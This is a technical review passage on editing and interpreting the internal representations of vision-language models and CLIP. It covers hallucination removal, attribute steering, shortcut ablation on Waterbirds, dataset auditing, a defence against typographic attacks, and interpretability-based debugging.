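A single token can carry several properties. Fan and colleagues drew small objects that each fitted into one patch. The model recognised only six of them, but for five of those it also gave the right colour and number. An edit that recolours such an object has to leave the token's other properties unchanged. When they drew letters on a differently coloured background, the model often reported the background's colour, which is another reason to include neighbouring tokens when recolouring something small.

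The depth of the edit also matters. Neo and colleagues blocked the last token, where the answer forms, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the correct answers intact, and blocking it in layers 1 to 10 left all of them intact. Much of the direct transfer from these tokens to the last token therefore happens in the later half of the model, and an edit has to come before it. When they blocked this attention in every layer, 67% of answers were still correct, so information about the object also reaches the answer through other tokens.

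The same edit to the visual tokens can be reused for any question if the image comes before the question. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that a token in these language models attends only to what precedes it, so a question that follows the image cannot change the visual tokens.

### Projecting an object away

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to decide what to remove. A model hallucinates when it describes something that isn't in the picture, such as a dining table in a park. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the visual tokens would support a hallucinated object less than a real one. For each object mentioned in a caption, they took the highest probability the logit lens gave its name across all visual tokens and layers, and called this the model's *internal confidence*.

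Internal confidence was tested on captions for 5,000 photographs from COCO, where people have labelled 80 kinds of object. A score of 0.5 means a measure separates real from hallucinated objects no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Internal confidence scored 0.83 for the model InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA 1.5. The probability each model assigned to the object's word while writing the caption scored only 0.55 and 0.47, respectively.

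Internal confidence can be misleading for broad words. The visual tokens of a person may decode to "skier" or "doctor", which leaves "person" with a low probability even though the image does contain a person.

To remove an object, Jiang and colleagues pass its name through the language model and take the vector $\mathbf{t}$ of the last token at a chosen layer. Their algorithm, ProjectAway, then changes every visual token $\mathbf{k}$ that has a positive dot product with $\mathbf{t}$:

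$$\mathbf{k}' = \mathbf{k} - \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{t}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary projection used on CLIP embeddings. But Jiang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.5$ for InstructBLIP and $\alpha = 3.5$ for LLaVA, which reverses the component along $\mathbf{t}$. If $\mathbf{k}$ is (2, 1) and $\mathbf{t}$ is (1, 0), a strength of 1 gives (0, 1) and a strength of 3.5 gives (−5, 1). In the second case, the component along $\mathbf{t}$ points away from the object and is two and a half times as large as before. Because $\mathbf{t}$ is not a difference between two words, it may also include components unrelated to the object.

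The edit removed hallucinated objects far more often than real ones:

| | Hallucinated objects removed | Real objects removed |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 86.0% | 6.9% |

This difference is useful for correcting captions, because wrongly flagging a real object does little harm. It also makes ProjectAway, at these settings, a poor tool for removing objects that are in the picture, although Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that it erases both real and hallucinated objects at high rates. They tuned the settings on hallucinations, so a stronger edit might remove more real objects.

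In the practical test, the method had to detect hallucinations as well as remove them. Jiang and colleagues removed every mentioned object for which the model's internal confidence fell below a threshold, then counted the hallucinated objects left in captions of 500 new photographs. They compared the results with those of beam search, a standard way of generating text, and OPERA, an earlier method for reducing hallucinations.

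| | Beam search | OPERA | ProjectAway |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 564 | 472 | 419 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 583 | 462 | 444 |

ProjectAway reduced hallucinations by 25.7% in InstructBLIP and 23.8% in LLaVA compared with beam search. Its advantage over OPERA was about 11% in InstructBLIP and 4% in LLaVA. In two newer models, ProjectAway lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 23.8% to 17.2% (LLaVA-NeXT) and from 9.2% to 6.6% (Cambrian-1). The captions still mentioned as many of the real objects.

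The side effects depend on $\alpha$ and the choice of layers. As $\alpha$ increases, captions eventually turn into nonsense and mention no objects correctly. Most combinations of layers made InstructBLIP lose real objects, while LLaVA tolerated many. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may differ because fine-tuning brought LLaVA's visual tokens closer to its text vectors, whereas InstructBLIP's language model stayed fixed.

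Removing an object can also lead the model to mention others. When Jiang and colleagues targeted the real objects in captions, the number of hallucinated objects rose from 4,545 to 5,078 in InstructBLIP and from 4,372 to 4,583 in LLaVA. In one edited description of a coastline, "several cars" replaced the boats and people. The counts cover only COCO's 80 kinds of object, so they exclude hallucinations of anything else. Jiang and colleagues also show a few corrected colours and numbers, but did not measure how well the method works on attributes.

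### Decoder-as-a-Probe

A yellow taxi's tokens mostly decode to words for the taxi, so a lens helps little with its colour. Decoder-as-a-Probe (DaP), a method from De Senneville and colleagues, makes it possible to choose the attribute. When a model answers a question about the taxi's colour, its language model (the *decoder*) turns the visual tokens into a score for "yellow". DaP approximates this calculation with a linear one, then uses the approximation in reverse to find the change in the tokens that would raise the score for "pink".

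The method starts with a question that selects the attribute. An open question, such as "Which word best describes the color of the taxi?", covers every colour that is a single token. A closed question, such as "Is the taxi blurry? Answer yes or no.", covers one property, which can take several words to describe.

With the question fixed, the decoder is a function $f$ that turns the visual tokens $V$ into the final vector $\mathbf{h}$. For small changes around a sample image, derivatives show how $\mathbf{h}$ responds to each token. DaP simplifies this in two ways. It ignores tokens outside the object, and it assumes that every token on the object has the same influence. Only the average $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ of the object's tokens then matters:

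$$f(V') \approx f(V) + J\,(\hat{\mathbf{v}}' - \hat{\mathbf{v}})$$

Each entry of the matrix $J$ gives the change in one number of $\mathbf{h}$ per unit change in one number of $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. A single image gives a noisy estimate, so DaP averages $J$ over several sample images.

The score of a word is $\mathbf{w}_t^\top \mathbf{h}$, so a change $\Delta$ in the average token changes the score by about $\mathbf{w}_t^\top J \Delta$, which equals $(J^\top \mathbf{w}_t)^\top \Delta$. The vector $J^\top \mathbf{w}_t$ is therefore the word's direction among the visual tokens. To replace one word with another, DaP uses the difference

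$$\delta = J^\top(\mathbf{w}_{\text{target}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{source}})$$

and shifts every token on the object along it:

$$\mathbf{v}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{v}_i + \alpha\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the shift is as long as the object's average token, which is a large change.

Here is an invented example with two-dimensional vectors. Let "pink" be (1, 0), "yellow" be (0, 1), and

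$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\delta$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. Shifting the tokens by (0.6, 0.8), which is one unit along $\delta$, changes $\mathbf{h}$ by (3.6, −1.4) and increases the lead of "pink" over "yellow" by 5 points. A one-unit shift along (1, 0) would increase the lead by 3 points, and one along (0, 1) would increase it by 4. If the linear approximation is accurate, no shift of the same length increases the lead more than a shift along $\delta$.

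Calculating all of $J$ for Qwen3-VL-4B would take 2,560 backward passes per image, one for each number in $\mathbf{h}$. An edit needs only the directions of the words involved, and each direction takes one pass.

For open questions, De Senneville and colleagues also took $\mathbf{h}$ from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. In the last layer, inputs that lead to the same answer have almost identical vectors, so $\mathbf{h}$ stays nearly constant and then changes abruptly where the answer changes. Derivatives describe such abrupt changes poorly. Using the earlier layer raised DaP's accuracy at recognising familiar attributes from 61.9% to 75.5%.

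### Steering Qwen3-VL

De Senneville and colleagues tested the edits on VAW (Visual Attributes in the Wild), a dataset of 261,000 objects with labelled attributes. For each attribute type, they estimated $J$ from images of the four most common values, which they call *seen* concepts. They then shifted the tokens of other objects towards a target and asked Qwen3-VL-4B about the attribute, wording the question differently from the one used to estimate $J$. An edit counted as successful if the model's top answer, out of its whole vocabulary, was the target.

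The table gives success rates at $\alpha = 1$. The centroid method uses the average token of each concept as its direction.

| Method | Images per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 0 | 6.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Centroids | 256 | 39.8% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Trained probe | 256 | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
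| DaP | 1 | 75.2% | 76.5% | 82.0% | 57.2% | 27.5% |
| DaP | 16 | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 43.8% |
| DaP, unseen targets | 16 | 25.2% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 35.1% | 20.7% |

DaP changed the reported colour in 83.5% of cases with 16 images per concept, compared with 57.0% for a probe trained on 256 images. Part of this advantage arises because DaP needs less strength to have the same effect. With a single image, it needed about half as much as the trained probe, so a comparison at one fixed strength favours DaP.

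When choosing among the four seen colours, the embedding lens recognised them almost as well as a probe trained on 16 images per concept (51.7% against 55.0%), but editing with it hardly ever changed the model's answer. So a direction that identifies a colour fairly well can be almost useless for editing it.

The last row of the table is the best test of whether DaP has found a general space of colours, because $J$ came from images of other colours. DaP succeeded in about a quarter of these cases and the embedding lens in 0.7%, while a probe trained on the seen colours has no direction for the unseen ones. The pink taxi edit worked even though neither yellow nor pink was among the seen colours, but the benchmark suggests that many such edits would fail. Some of the failures come from the vocabulary. "Maroon" has no token of its own and begins with the token "mar". Steering towards it never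 worked, and in 11 of 19 attempts the model answered "brown".

These tests used simpler pictures than the taxi photograph. De Senneville and colleagues cropped each picture to the object plus a 20% margin, so little background remained to complicate the edit.

### What else the edit changes

To measure specificity, de Senneville and colleagues adjusted each method's strength until it succeeded 40% of the time, then asked the model about things the edit should not affect. The first test used yes-or-no questions and edits to any of 570 attributes. Every method used 16 positive and 16 negative images per attribute.

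| Method | Unrelated attribute changed | Object name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Trained probe | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| DaP | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The second test covered edits to colour, material, shape and activity. With 256 images per concept, the trained probe changed unrelated attributes in 5.9% of cases and the object's name in 10.9%. DaP's rates with 16 images per concept were 4.3% and 8.7%. More data therefore brings the probe close to DaP on specificity. These figures are for edits that fail more often than they succeed, and the stronger edits behind the success rates above probably have more side effects.

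The model's answers to indirect questions suggest that an edit can affect its reasoning as well as a single word in its answer. In the photograph with the taxi, Qwen3-VL-4B treated motion blur as a sign that a car was moving. When de Senneville and colleagues removed "blurry" from the car's tokens, the model described the car as stopped. When they instead added "parked" and left the blur in place, it invented a cause for the blur. After an edit to a wooden dock, it answered that the water below was visible because the floor was made of glass panels.

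These are selected examples. De Senneville and colleagues report that when they changed four attributes at once, the answer did not always mention all four and depended on how the question was worded. They also say the method could be misused.

DaP transferred to four other models, though less well to unseen colours:

| Model | Seen colours, DaP (16 images) | Seen colours, probe (256 images) | Unseen colours, DaP |
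|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 50.2% | 19.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.5% | 51.7% | 22.2% |
| Idefics3-8B | 77.0% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 69.8% | 28.2% | 9.0% |

The directions also work across languages to some extent. De Senneville and colleagues estimated them with English questions, then questioned the edited Qwen3-VL-4B in Chinese. The success rate was 83.0% for seen colours, almost the same as in English, but for object names it fell from 43.8% in English to 11.7% in Chinese.

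### Gradual changes between concepts

Words divide colours into separate categories, but the colours in photographs vary continuously. A model trained to answer in words might have sorted its visual tokens into those same categories. De Senneville and colleagues tested this with three artificial sequences of 11 images each. In the first, a shape changed from yellow through orange to red. In the second, a line widened into a square, and in the third, a standing man tilted until he was lying down.

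They measured each image's tokens along DaP's directions for the concepts in the sequence. The tokens moved gradually from one concept to the other, and followed a straight line when plotted against the first and last concepts, such as yellow and red. This is encouraging for partial edits, such as making a yellow taxi slightly more orange, but the evidence comes from only three sequences of simple drawings.

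### How closely DaP follows the model

DaP can also read tokens instead of changing them, by scoring each word with $\mathbf{w}_t^\top J(\hat{\mathbf{v}} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}_0)$, where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_0$ is the average over the sample images. This score leaves out the decoder's average output, which would favour common words and colours that happened to appear in the sample images. But without the average output, DaP may return "taxi" for a question about colour. De Senneville and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist the 200 most likely words for an attribute, or 5,000 for object names, and DaP picks its answer from that list.

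Even with this filter, DaP matched Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to open questions only 32.1% of the time for seen attributes and 30.3% for unseen ones. Some differences were small, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", and the model's answer was among DaP's top five in 64.7% of cases for seen attributes and 51.6% for unseen ones. A linear formula thus reproduces only part of the decoder's calculation. An edit can still succeed, because the direction only has to raise the target's score far enough above the others.

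Yes-or-no questions are easier. DaP agreed with the model on 76.0% of them, compared with 58.6% for always giving the model's most common answer for each attribute. DaP struggled most with properties of small parts. For example, the model recognised whether someone was laughing in 95.1% of cases and DaP in 65.9%, perhaps because averaging all the tokens on a person dilutes the few that cover the face.

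DaP can also confuse different meanings of a word. It named 20% of orange-coloured objects "orange", as if they were the fruit, compared with 4% for the model itself. When de Senneville and colleagues asked "What state is this in?", they wanted answers such as "wet" or "open", but DaP listed California and Texas among the likely answers because the model interpreted the question as one about geography.

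The question affects $J$ itself as well as the list of possible answers. De Senneville and colleagues estimated a separate matrix for each type of attribute from the same 64 objects. The other types could be identified well above chance with each matrix, so the matrices share much of their structure. But a gap remained, and the matrix for colour cannot fully replace the one for activity.

### Directions from a text-trained autoencoder

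Sparse autoencoders are another source of directions. Researchers have already trained them on language models' text vectors and labelled the resulting features. If those features also described visual tokens, nobody would have to label visual features from scratch. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in models built like LLaVA.

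Their method, VISTA, trains the projector with an extra loss. If $\mathbf{e}^l$ is a visual token at layer $l$ and $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is an autoencoder trained on text at that layer, the loss is the average of

$$\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(\mathbf{e}^l) - \mathbf{e}^l \rVert^2$$

over the chosen layers. It is small when the text features can rebuild the visual tokens accurately. The vision encoder, language model and autoencoder stay fixed, but the projector trains on more than a million examples, so VISTA is not training-free.

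To remove an object, Kravets and colleagues subtract a multiple of its feature's learned direction from the tokens that cover the object. To replace the object, they add another feature's direction, which can change "a running dog" to "a running cat" in the model's description. They report improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the best method that used only visual features.

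They take this as causal evidence that visual tokens share the features of text. The edits show that text features can control what the model reports about part of an image, but the extra loss had trained the projector to make the tokens fit those features. Without that loss, visual tokens came to resemble text in the later layers of Gemma, a family of language models from Google, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The loss also made the most active features match something in the picture more than three times as often. Text-trained features may therefore be much less useful for editing a model trained without it.

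How well the features could be localised depended heavily on the vision encoder. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activated an object's feature lay inside the box around the object. It did in 92.7% of cases with the encoder DINOv2, which learned from images alone, but in only 20.1% with CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models, though it stayed well behind DINOv2.

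This is compatible with the finding by Neo and colleagues that LLaVA 1.5 depends mainly on the tokens around an object, even though its encoder is CLIP. The two tests measure different things, and a background token can activate the "cat" feature most strongly while the model still relies on the tokens that cover the cat. Jiang and colleagues also located objects in LLaVA 1.5 by applying the logit lens to each token, and their outlines were about as accurate as those from CLIP's patch contributions (an mIoU of 54.3% against 53.6%). For an edit confined to one object in a CLIP-based model, the object's position in the picture may therefore be a better guide than the place where a feature is most active.

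## Uses in interpretability research

### Testing for a misleading cue

If removing a concept from a model changes its answers, the model was relying on that concept. Researchers use this test to find out whether a classifier recognises an object or only its usual surroundings.

The standard dataset for this test is Waterbirds, which puts photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. In the training images, most birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background alone. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. It can reveal a shortcut that overall accuracy hides. The LAION-trained ViT-L-14, for example, classifies 73.1% of the images correctly without any training on Waterbirds, but only 47.7% of the landbirds on water, slightly below the 50% expected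 from guessing.

Gandelsman and colleagues tried to remove background information from three CLIP models. They read the descriptions that TextSpan had chosen for the attention heads, marked those that deal with places, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. The table gives accuracy for each group.

| Model | | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
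| ViT-B-16 | Intact | 86.1% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 96.1% |
| | Ablated | 80.5% | 81.6% | 57.5% | 94.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | Intact | 93.1% | 66.2% | 47.7% | 94.8% |
| | Ablated | 92.1% | 77.8% | 72.9% | 94.9% |
| ViT-H-14 | Intact | 69.8% | 37.2% | 71.0% | 96.4% |
| | Ablated | 62.3% | 43.3% | 87.9% | 98.0% |

In ViT-L-14, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points, while accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds hardly changed. The model therefore did not need the location heads to recognise those birds.

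Removing heads at random can also help. As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% in ViT-B-16, 57.7% in ViT-L-14 and 37.0% in ViT-H-14. In ViT-L-14, the best random ablation raised accuracy by ten points, compared with 25 for ablating the location heads. In ViT-B-16, it achieved more than half of the gain from ablating the location heads. Reporting the best of five makes this a demanding control, but ablating the location heads still gave higher accuracy in all three models.

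The edit shrank the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds by a similar proportion in both models. For waterbirds, the gap fell from 32.6 to 19.0 points in ViT-H-14 and from 26.9 to 14.3 in ViT-L-14. Worst-group accuracy, however, rose by only 6.1 points in ViT-H-14, from 37.2% to 43.3%, much less than in ViT-L-14. ViT-H-14 also classifies too many birds as landbirds, which removing the background cannot correct. Before the edit, it recognised only 69.8% of waterbirds even when they were shown on water.

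Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L-14 to compare removing whole heads with removing single directions inside heads. With SITH, they found the singular vectors related to backgrounds and set their singular values to zero. They zero-ablated the TextSpan heads instead of mean-ablating them to make the comparison fair.

| Edit to ViT-L-14 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
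| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Location heads zero-ablated | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background singular values set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random figures are averages over five runs, each of which removed as many singular values as the SITH edit. SITH's 2.6-point advantage over removing whole heads is smaller than the difference between the two ways of ablating a head, since mean-ablation gave 72.9% in the original experiment. Setting a singular value to zero also deletes the amount that a head writes along that direction for every image, so keeping the average amount might improve SITH's result too.

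Other Waterbirds results are harder to compare. Trager and colleagues also improved worst-group accuracy, by averaging captions over backgrounds, but their unedited model already had much higher average accuracy than the one here. SpLiCE's improvement was for a trained probe on a smaller CLIP model. That probe could learn the shortcut from the Waterbirds training images, while a zero-shot classifier could only have learned it from CLIP's original training data.

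In every case, someone already knew that the background was the misleading cue. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads by hand, and Gentile and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini which word lists referred to backgrounds or locations. These experiments confirm that CLIP uses a known shortcut and that the edits weaken it, but they don't show that the same methods would find a shortcut nobody knew about.

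### Auditing a dataset

SpLiCE can help find unknown shortcuts because it describes images without requiring researchers to specify what to look for. To audit a dataset, researchers decompose every image into weighted words, average the weights within each class and look for words unrelated to the class's definition.

SpLiCE's developers listed the most common concepts in the "woman" and "man" classes of CIFAR100, a dataset of small labelled photographs. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the top ten for "woman". For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The developers then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat bare skin as a sign that a person is a woman.

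Checking the images is essential, because a word can come from CLIP's own associations instead of the dataset. In ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. For monarch butterflies, however, SpLiCE listed "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images contained purple flowers. The 70 images confirm that the "woman" class contains a lot of swimwear and underwear. A count for the "man" class would show how much of the difference between the classes comes from the photographs and how much comes from CLIP linking such clothing more readily with women.

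The same averages can show how parts of a dataset differ. In the Waterbirds training images, "bamboo" had an average weight of 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the validation and test images, its weight was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds, so bamboo would help to tell the two classes apart during training but would be nearly useless afterwards. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" generally followed the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars in each year. This is good evidence that SpLiCE can track changes in how often a concept appears, at least for concepts that are easy to see and have a common name.

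### Words written in an image

One of SpLiCE's descriptions of a photograph included the text on a sign, which points to a weakness in CLIP. CLIP can treat a written word as evidence that the object it names is present, because its training captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. A *typographic attack* exploits this by adding a misleading word to an image, such as a label reading "bus" on a taxi.

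*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzynska, Torralba and Bau, 2022), which Gandelsman and colleagues cite, studied how CLIP entangles images of words with images of things. TextSpan later identified the letter head in ViT-L-14, and its list of text descriptions for another head also includes the letters N and J.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used this kind of specialisation to defend CLIP against misleading text in images. They found attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that extract information about written words and pass it to the class token. Ablating a selected group of these heads, without any fine-tuning, improved performance by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text added, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary version by less than 1%. The defence was competitive with methods that fine-tune the model.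 Hufe and colleagues also applied it to a model that diagnoses skin lesions, where a stray label could be dangerous and reading text is of little use.

Recognising ordinary objects rarely requires reading, so ImageNet-100 would miss most of the damage the edit does to CLIP's ability to use text. The small loss on that test therefore doesn't show that the edit does little harm on other tasks. A better test would be telling a pharmacy from a bakery by its sign, or finding a photograph of a particular book. The edit also removes the heads for every image, so it affects helpful labels as well as misleading ones.

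### What changes when a model adapts to a task

Researchers can also use concept names to study training. Fine-tuning might teach a model new visual features, or it might change how strongly the model uses features it already has. To investigate this, Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L-14 on datasets of flowers, pets and birds and compared each attention head before and after. They updated only the value and output matrices in the last four layers for ten epochs, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and restricts each update to a small number of directions.

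They compared the right singular vectors, the directions in which a head writes. Their measure repeatedly matches the most similar remaining pair of vectors, one from before and one from after. Let $s_n$ be the absolute cosine of the $n$th pair multiplied by the pair's two singular values. If $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma'_n$ are the $n$th-largest singular values before and after fine-tuning, the similarity is

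$$\mathrm{Sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (\sigma_n\,\sigma'_n)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the directions match perfectly. The similarity stayed high for all three datasets and both fine-tuning methods. Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing features and does not learn entirely new ones.

However, the measure mostly reflects a head's strongest directions. Suppose a head has two directions, with singular values of 3 and 1 both before and after fine-tuning. If the stronger direction stays the same and the weaker one is replaced by a completely new one, $s_1$ is 9 and $s_2$ is 0. The similarity is then $\sqrt{81/82}$, or 0.99, even though half of the directions are new. A high score therefore shows that the main directions survived, but the weaker ones could still contain new features.

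Gentile and colleagues also examined the change in each head's matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. They decomposed $\Delta W$ into singular vectors and used SITH's word-selection algorithm to describe each vector with a list of words. GPT-5-mini judged most of the lists relevant to the new task. After training on flowers, the lists for the top vectors included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower", and after training on pets they included "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau".

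These names show that the changes are related to the task, but not whether they are new features or stronger versions of old ones. If fine-tuning changed only the singular values, the difference would be

$$\Delta W = \sum_i (\sigma'_i - \sigma_i)\,u_i v_i^\top$$

and its singular vectors would be the ones the head already had. Comparing the singular vectors of $\Delta W$ with the original ones would therefore test the claim directly. It would also help to know how many of the original vectors GPT-5-mini would call relevant to flowers or pets, since CLIP had seen plenty of both before fine-tuning.

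*Prompt learning* adapts CLIP without changing either encoder. It replaces the words "a photo of a" before each class name with a learned sequence of vectors. These vectors usually improve accuracy but don't correspond to readable words. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, August 2026) used SpLiCE to decompose each class's text embedding before and after prompt learning, using the same 10,000 words. The paper tested CoOp, a well-known prompt-learning method, with a CLIP ResNet-50 on 11 datasets, using 16 training images per class.

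On average, only 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights were still in the top ten afterwards. Of the original ten, 6.8 fell below rank 100, and 6.8 of the new top ten came from below that rank. The change was smallest for pets, where 3.1 words stayed in the top ten, and largest for EuroSAT's satellite images, where 0.3 did. Many of the new words make little sense. For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land" class, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" also rose.

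Kamiya and colleagues give a geometric reason why the most obvious words may not gain weight. Let $z$ be the class's current text embedding, $f$ an image embedding, and $c$ the vector for a word, with $z$ and $f$ both of length 1. How much a small increase in the word's weight changes the match between image and class depends on

$$f^\top c - (f^\top z)(z^\top c)$$

In an invented example, let the class embedding $z$ be (1, 0) and the image embedding $f$ be (0.8, 0.6). For a word that points the same way as $z$, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, because adding more of the word only lengthens the class embedding, which does not change the cosine. For a word at (0, 1), the formula gives 0.6, so adding the word turns the class embedding towards the image. If "farmland" is already close to the embedding of "Annual Crop Land", adding more of it will not help much. However, CoOp adjusts the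 vectors in the prompt, not the weights of words, so the formula does not describe its training steps.

The change in words may also be partly an artefact. With Kamiya and colleagues' setting, a learned prompt needs about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98 with the original embedding, so the top ten are a small part of the description. Many dictionary words overlap, and a slight change in the embedding can make the Lasso replace one with another. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge both problems and did not test whether removing "baseman" would affect the classifier. Repeating the decomposition after small random changes to the embeddings would show how many words change for no meaningful reason.

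They also found that datasets with larger changes in word weights tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation is based on 11 datasets, including EuroSAT, which had the largest change in ranks and the largest gain (60.3 percentage points). They treat the result as exploratory.

The two studies looked at different encoders and used very different measures, which may explain why one found stable features and the other found that most of the top words changed. SITH's similarity score barely responds to changes in weak directions, while a ranking of overlapping words can change a great deal after a small shift. Kamiya and colleagues also cite PatchSAE, an earlier study that used a sparse autoencoder to examine prompt learning in both encoders. It found that prompt learning adjusted existing visual features rather than adding entirely new ones, which fits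 SITH's result better.

### Where edits have little effect

Removing backgrounds from Waterbirds is one of the most successful uses of concept editing. Gentile and colleagues also tried to make CLIP less sensitive to sexual, violent and other unsafe content, but this worked much less well. They tested the edit on ViSU, a dataset that pairs safe images and captions with unsafe versions. For each query, they used CLIP to search a mix of safe and unsafe items, then measured how often the matching safe item appeared in the first ten results, as a percentage of queries.

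| Query | Original CLIP | SITH edit | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

For unsafe text queries, the edit raised the score by only 0.2 points. One likely reason is that SITH edits the image encoder, so the embedding of an unsafe caption doesn't change. The edit can directly affect only unsafe image queries, for which the score rose by 1.5 points.

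Safe-CLIP, which other researchers trained to avoid unsafe content, did far better on unsafe queries. It started from a different CLIP model, so the difference is not entirely due to training. Gentile and colleagues point out that SITH beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the original model does too. The edit preserved ordinary performance mostly because it changed the model very little.

They also tried to improve classification of flowers, aircraft and textures by strengthening singular vectors whose words were related to the task and weakening the others. The effects were similarly small.

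| | Flowers 102 | FGVC-Aircraft | DTD (textures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.5% | 36.6% | 50.1% |
| Random scaling | 76.4% | 36.3% | 49.9% |
| SITH scaling | 77.5% | 36.9% | 50.9% |

The gains range from 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Random scaling slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets, so the word lists probably contain some useful information about which directions to strengthen. The formula never reduces a singular value by more than 20%, which limits both the damage and the benefit. It also cannot add distinctions the model lacks. If CLIP has no direction that separates two similar aircraft, strengthening every direction related to aircraft will not help tell them apart.

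### Debugging a wrong answer

When a text-generating model makes a mistake, the vision encoder may have failed to detect something, or the language model may not have used what the encoder detected. ProjectAway can remove a hallucinated object from a caption, but it doesn't explain other kinds of error. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating these other errors. The tool lets a user see which visual concepts are active while the model produces each word, then change those concepts and run the model again.

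The tool depends on a sparse autoencoder, which must be trained. Lim and colleagues trained it on the vectors of a frozen CLIP vision encoder, and it turns the 1,024 numbers for each patch into 32,768 features. A user works out what a feature means from the images that activate it most.

To connect these features to an answer, the tool takes the attention that each output word pays to the image patches, averaged over all layers and heads of the language model. If $a_i$ is the attention to patch $i$ and $h_{i,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ there, the feature's score for that word is

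$$r_k = \sum_i a_i\,h_{i,k}$$

Suppose the word "taxi" gives one patch an attention weight of 0.8 and another 0.2. A "wheel" feature with an activation of 2 on the first patch scores 1.6, while a "cloud" feature with an activation of 5 on the second scores 1.0. An ordinary average over the two patches would rank "cloud" first. The tool keeps the 20 highest-scoring features for each word and groups those that are active for the same words. Grouping them makes it easier to remove a whole concept, which a related feature may otherwise still represent. In one generated caption, Lim and colleagues found four such groups, and removing each group deleted only the matching part of the description.

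They used the tool on three pictures that LLaVA-Next-8B had misread or could read in more than one way:

- Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, the model answered "on a surface", although it attended to the hand and features for knitted gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten".
- It described an elderly person with a walker as sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".
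- It described an optical illusion as a duck, although features for rabbits were also active. Removing the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features made it describe a rabbit.

Lim and colleagues interpret these as three kinds of failure: a correct visual cue that the model does not connect to the right word, a misleading cue, and a valid interpretation that the model leaves out of its answer.

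These explanations are plausible, but each result could have another explanation. The reworded question about the cup mentions a mitten, which may have suggested the answer. Asking the same question about a cup that really is on a table would help test this. Removing features for sitting could make the model say "standing" even when a person is seated. In the duck example, strengthening the rabbit features may have added evidence that the original image vectors did not contain in any useful amount. Removing only the duck features would better test whether those vectors already represented a rabbit.

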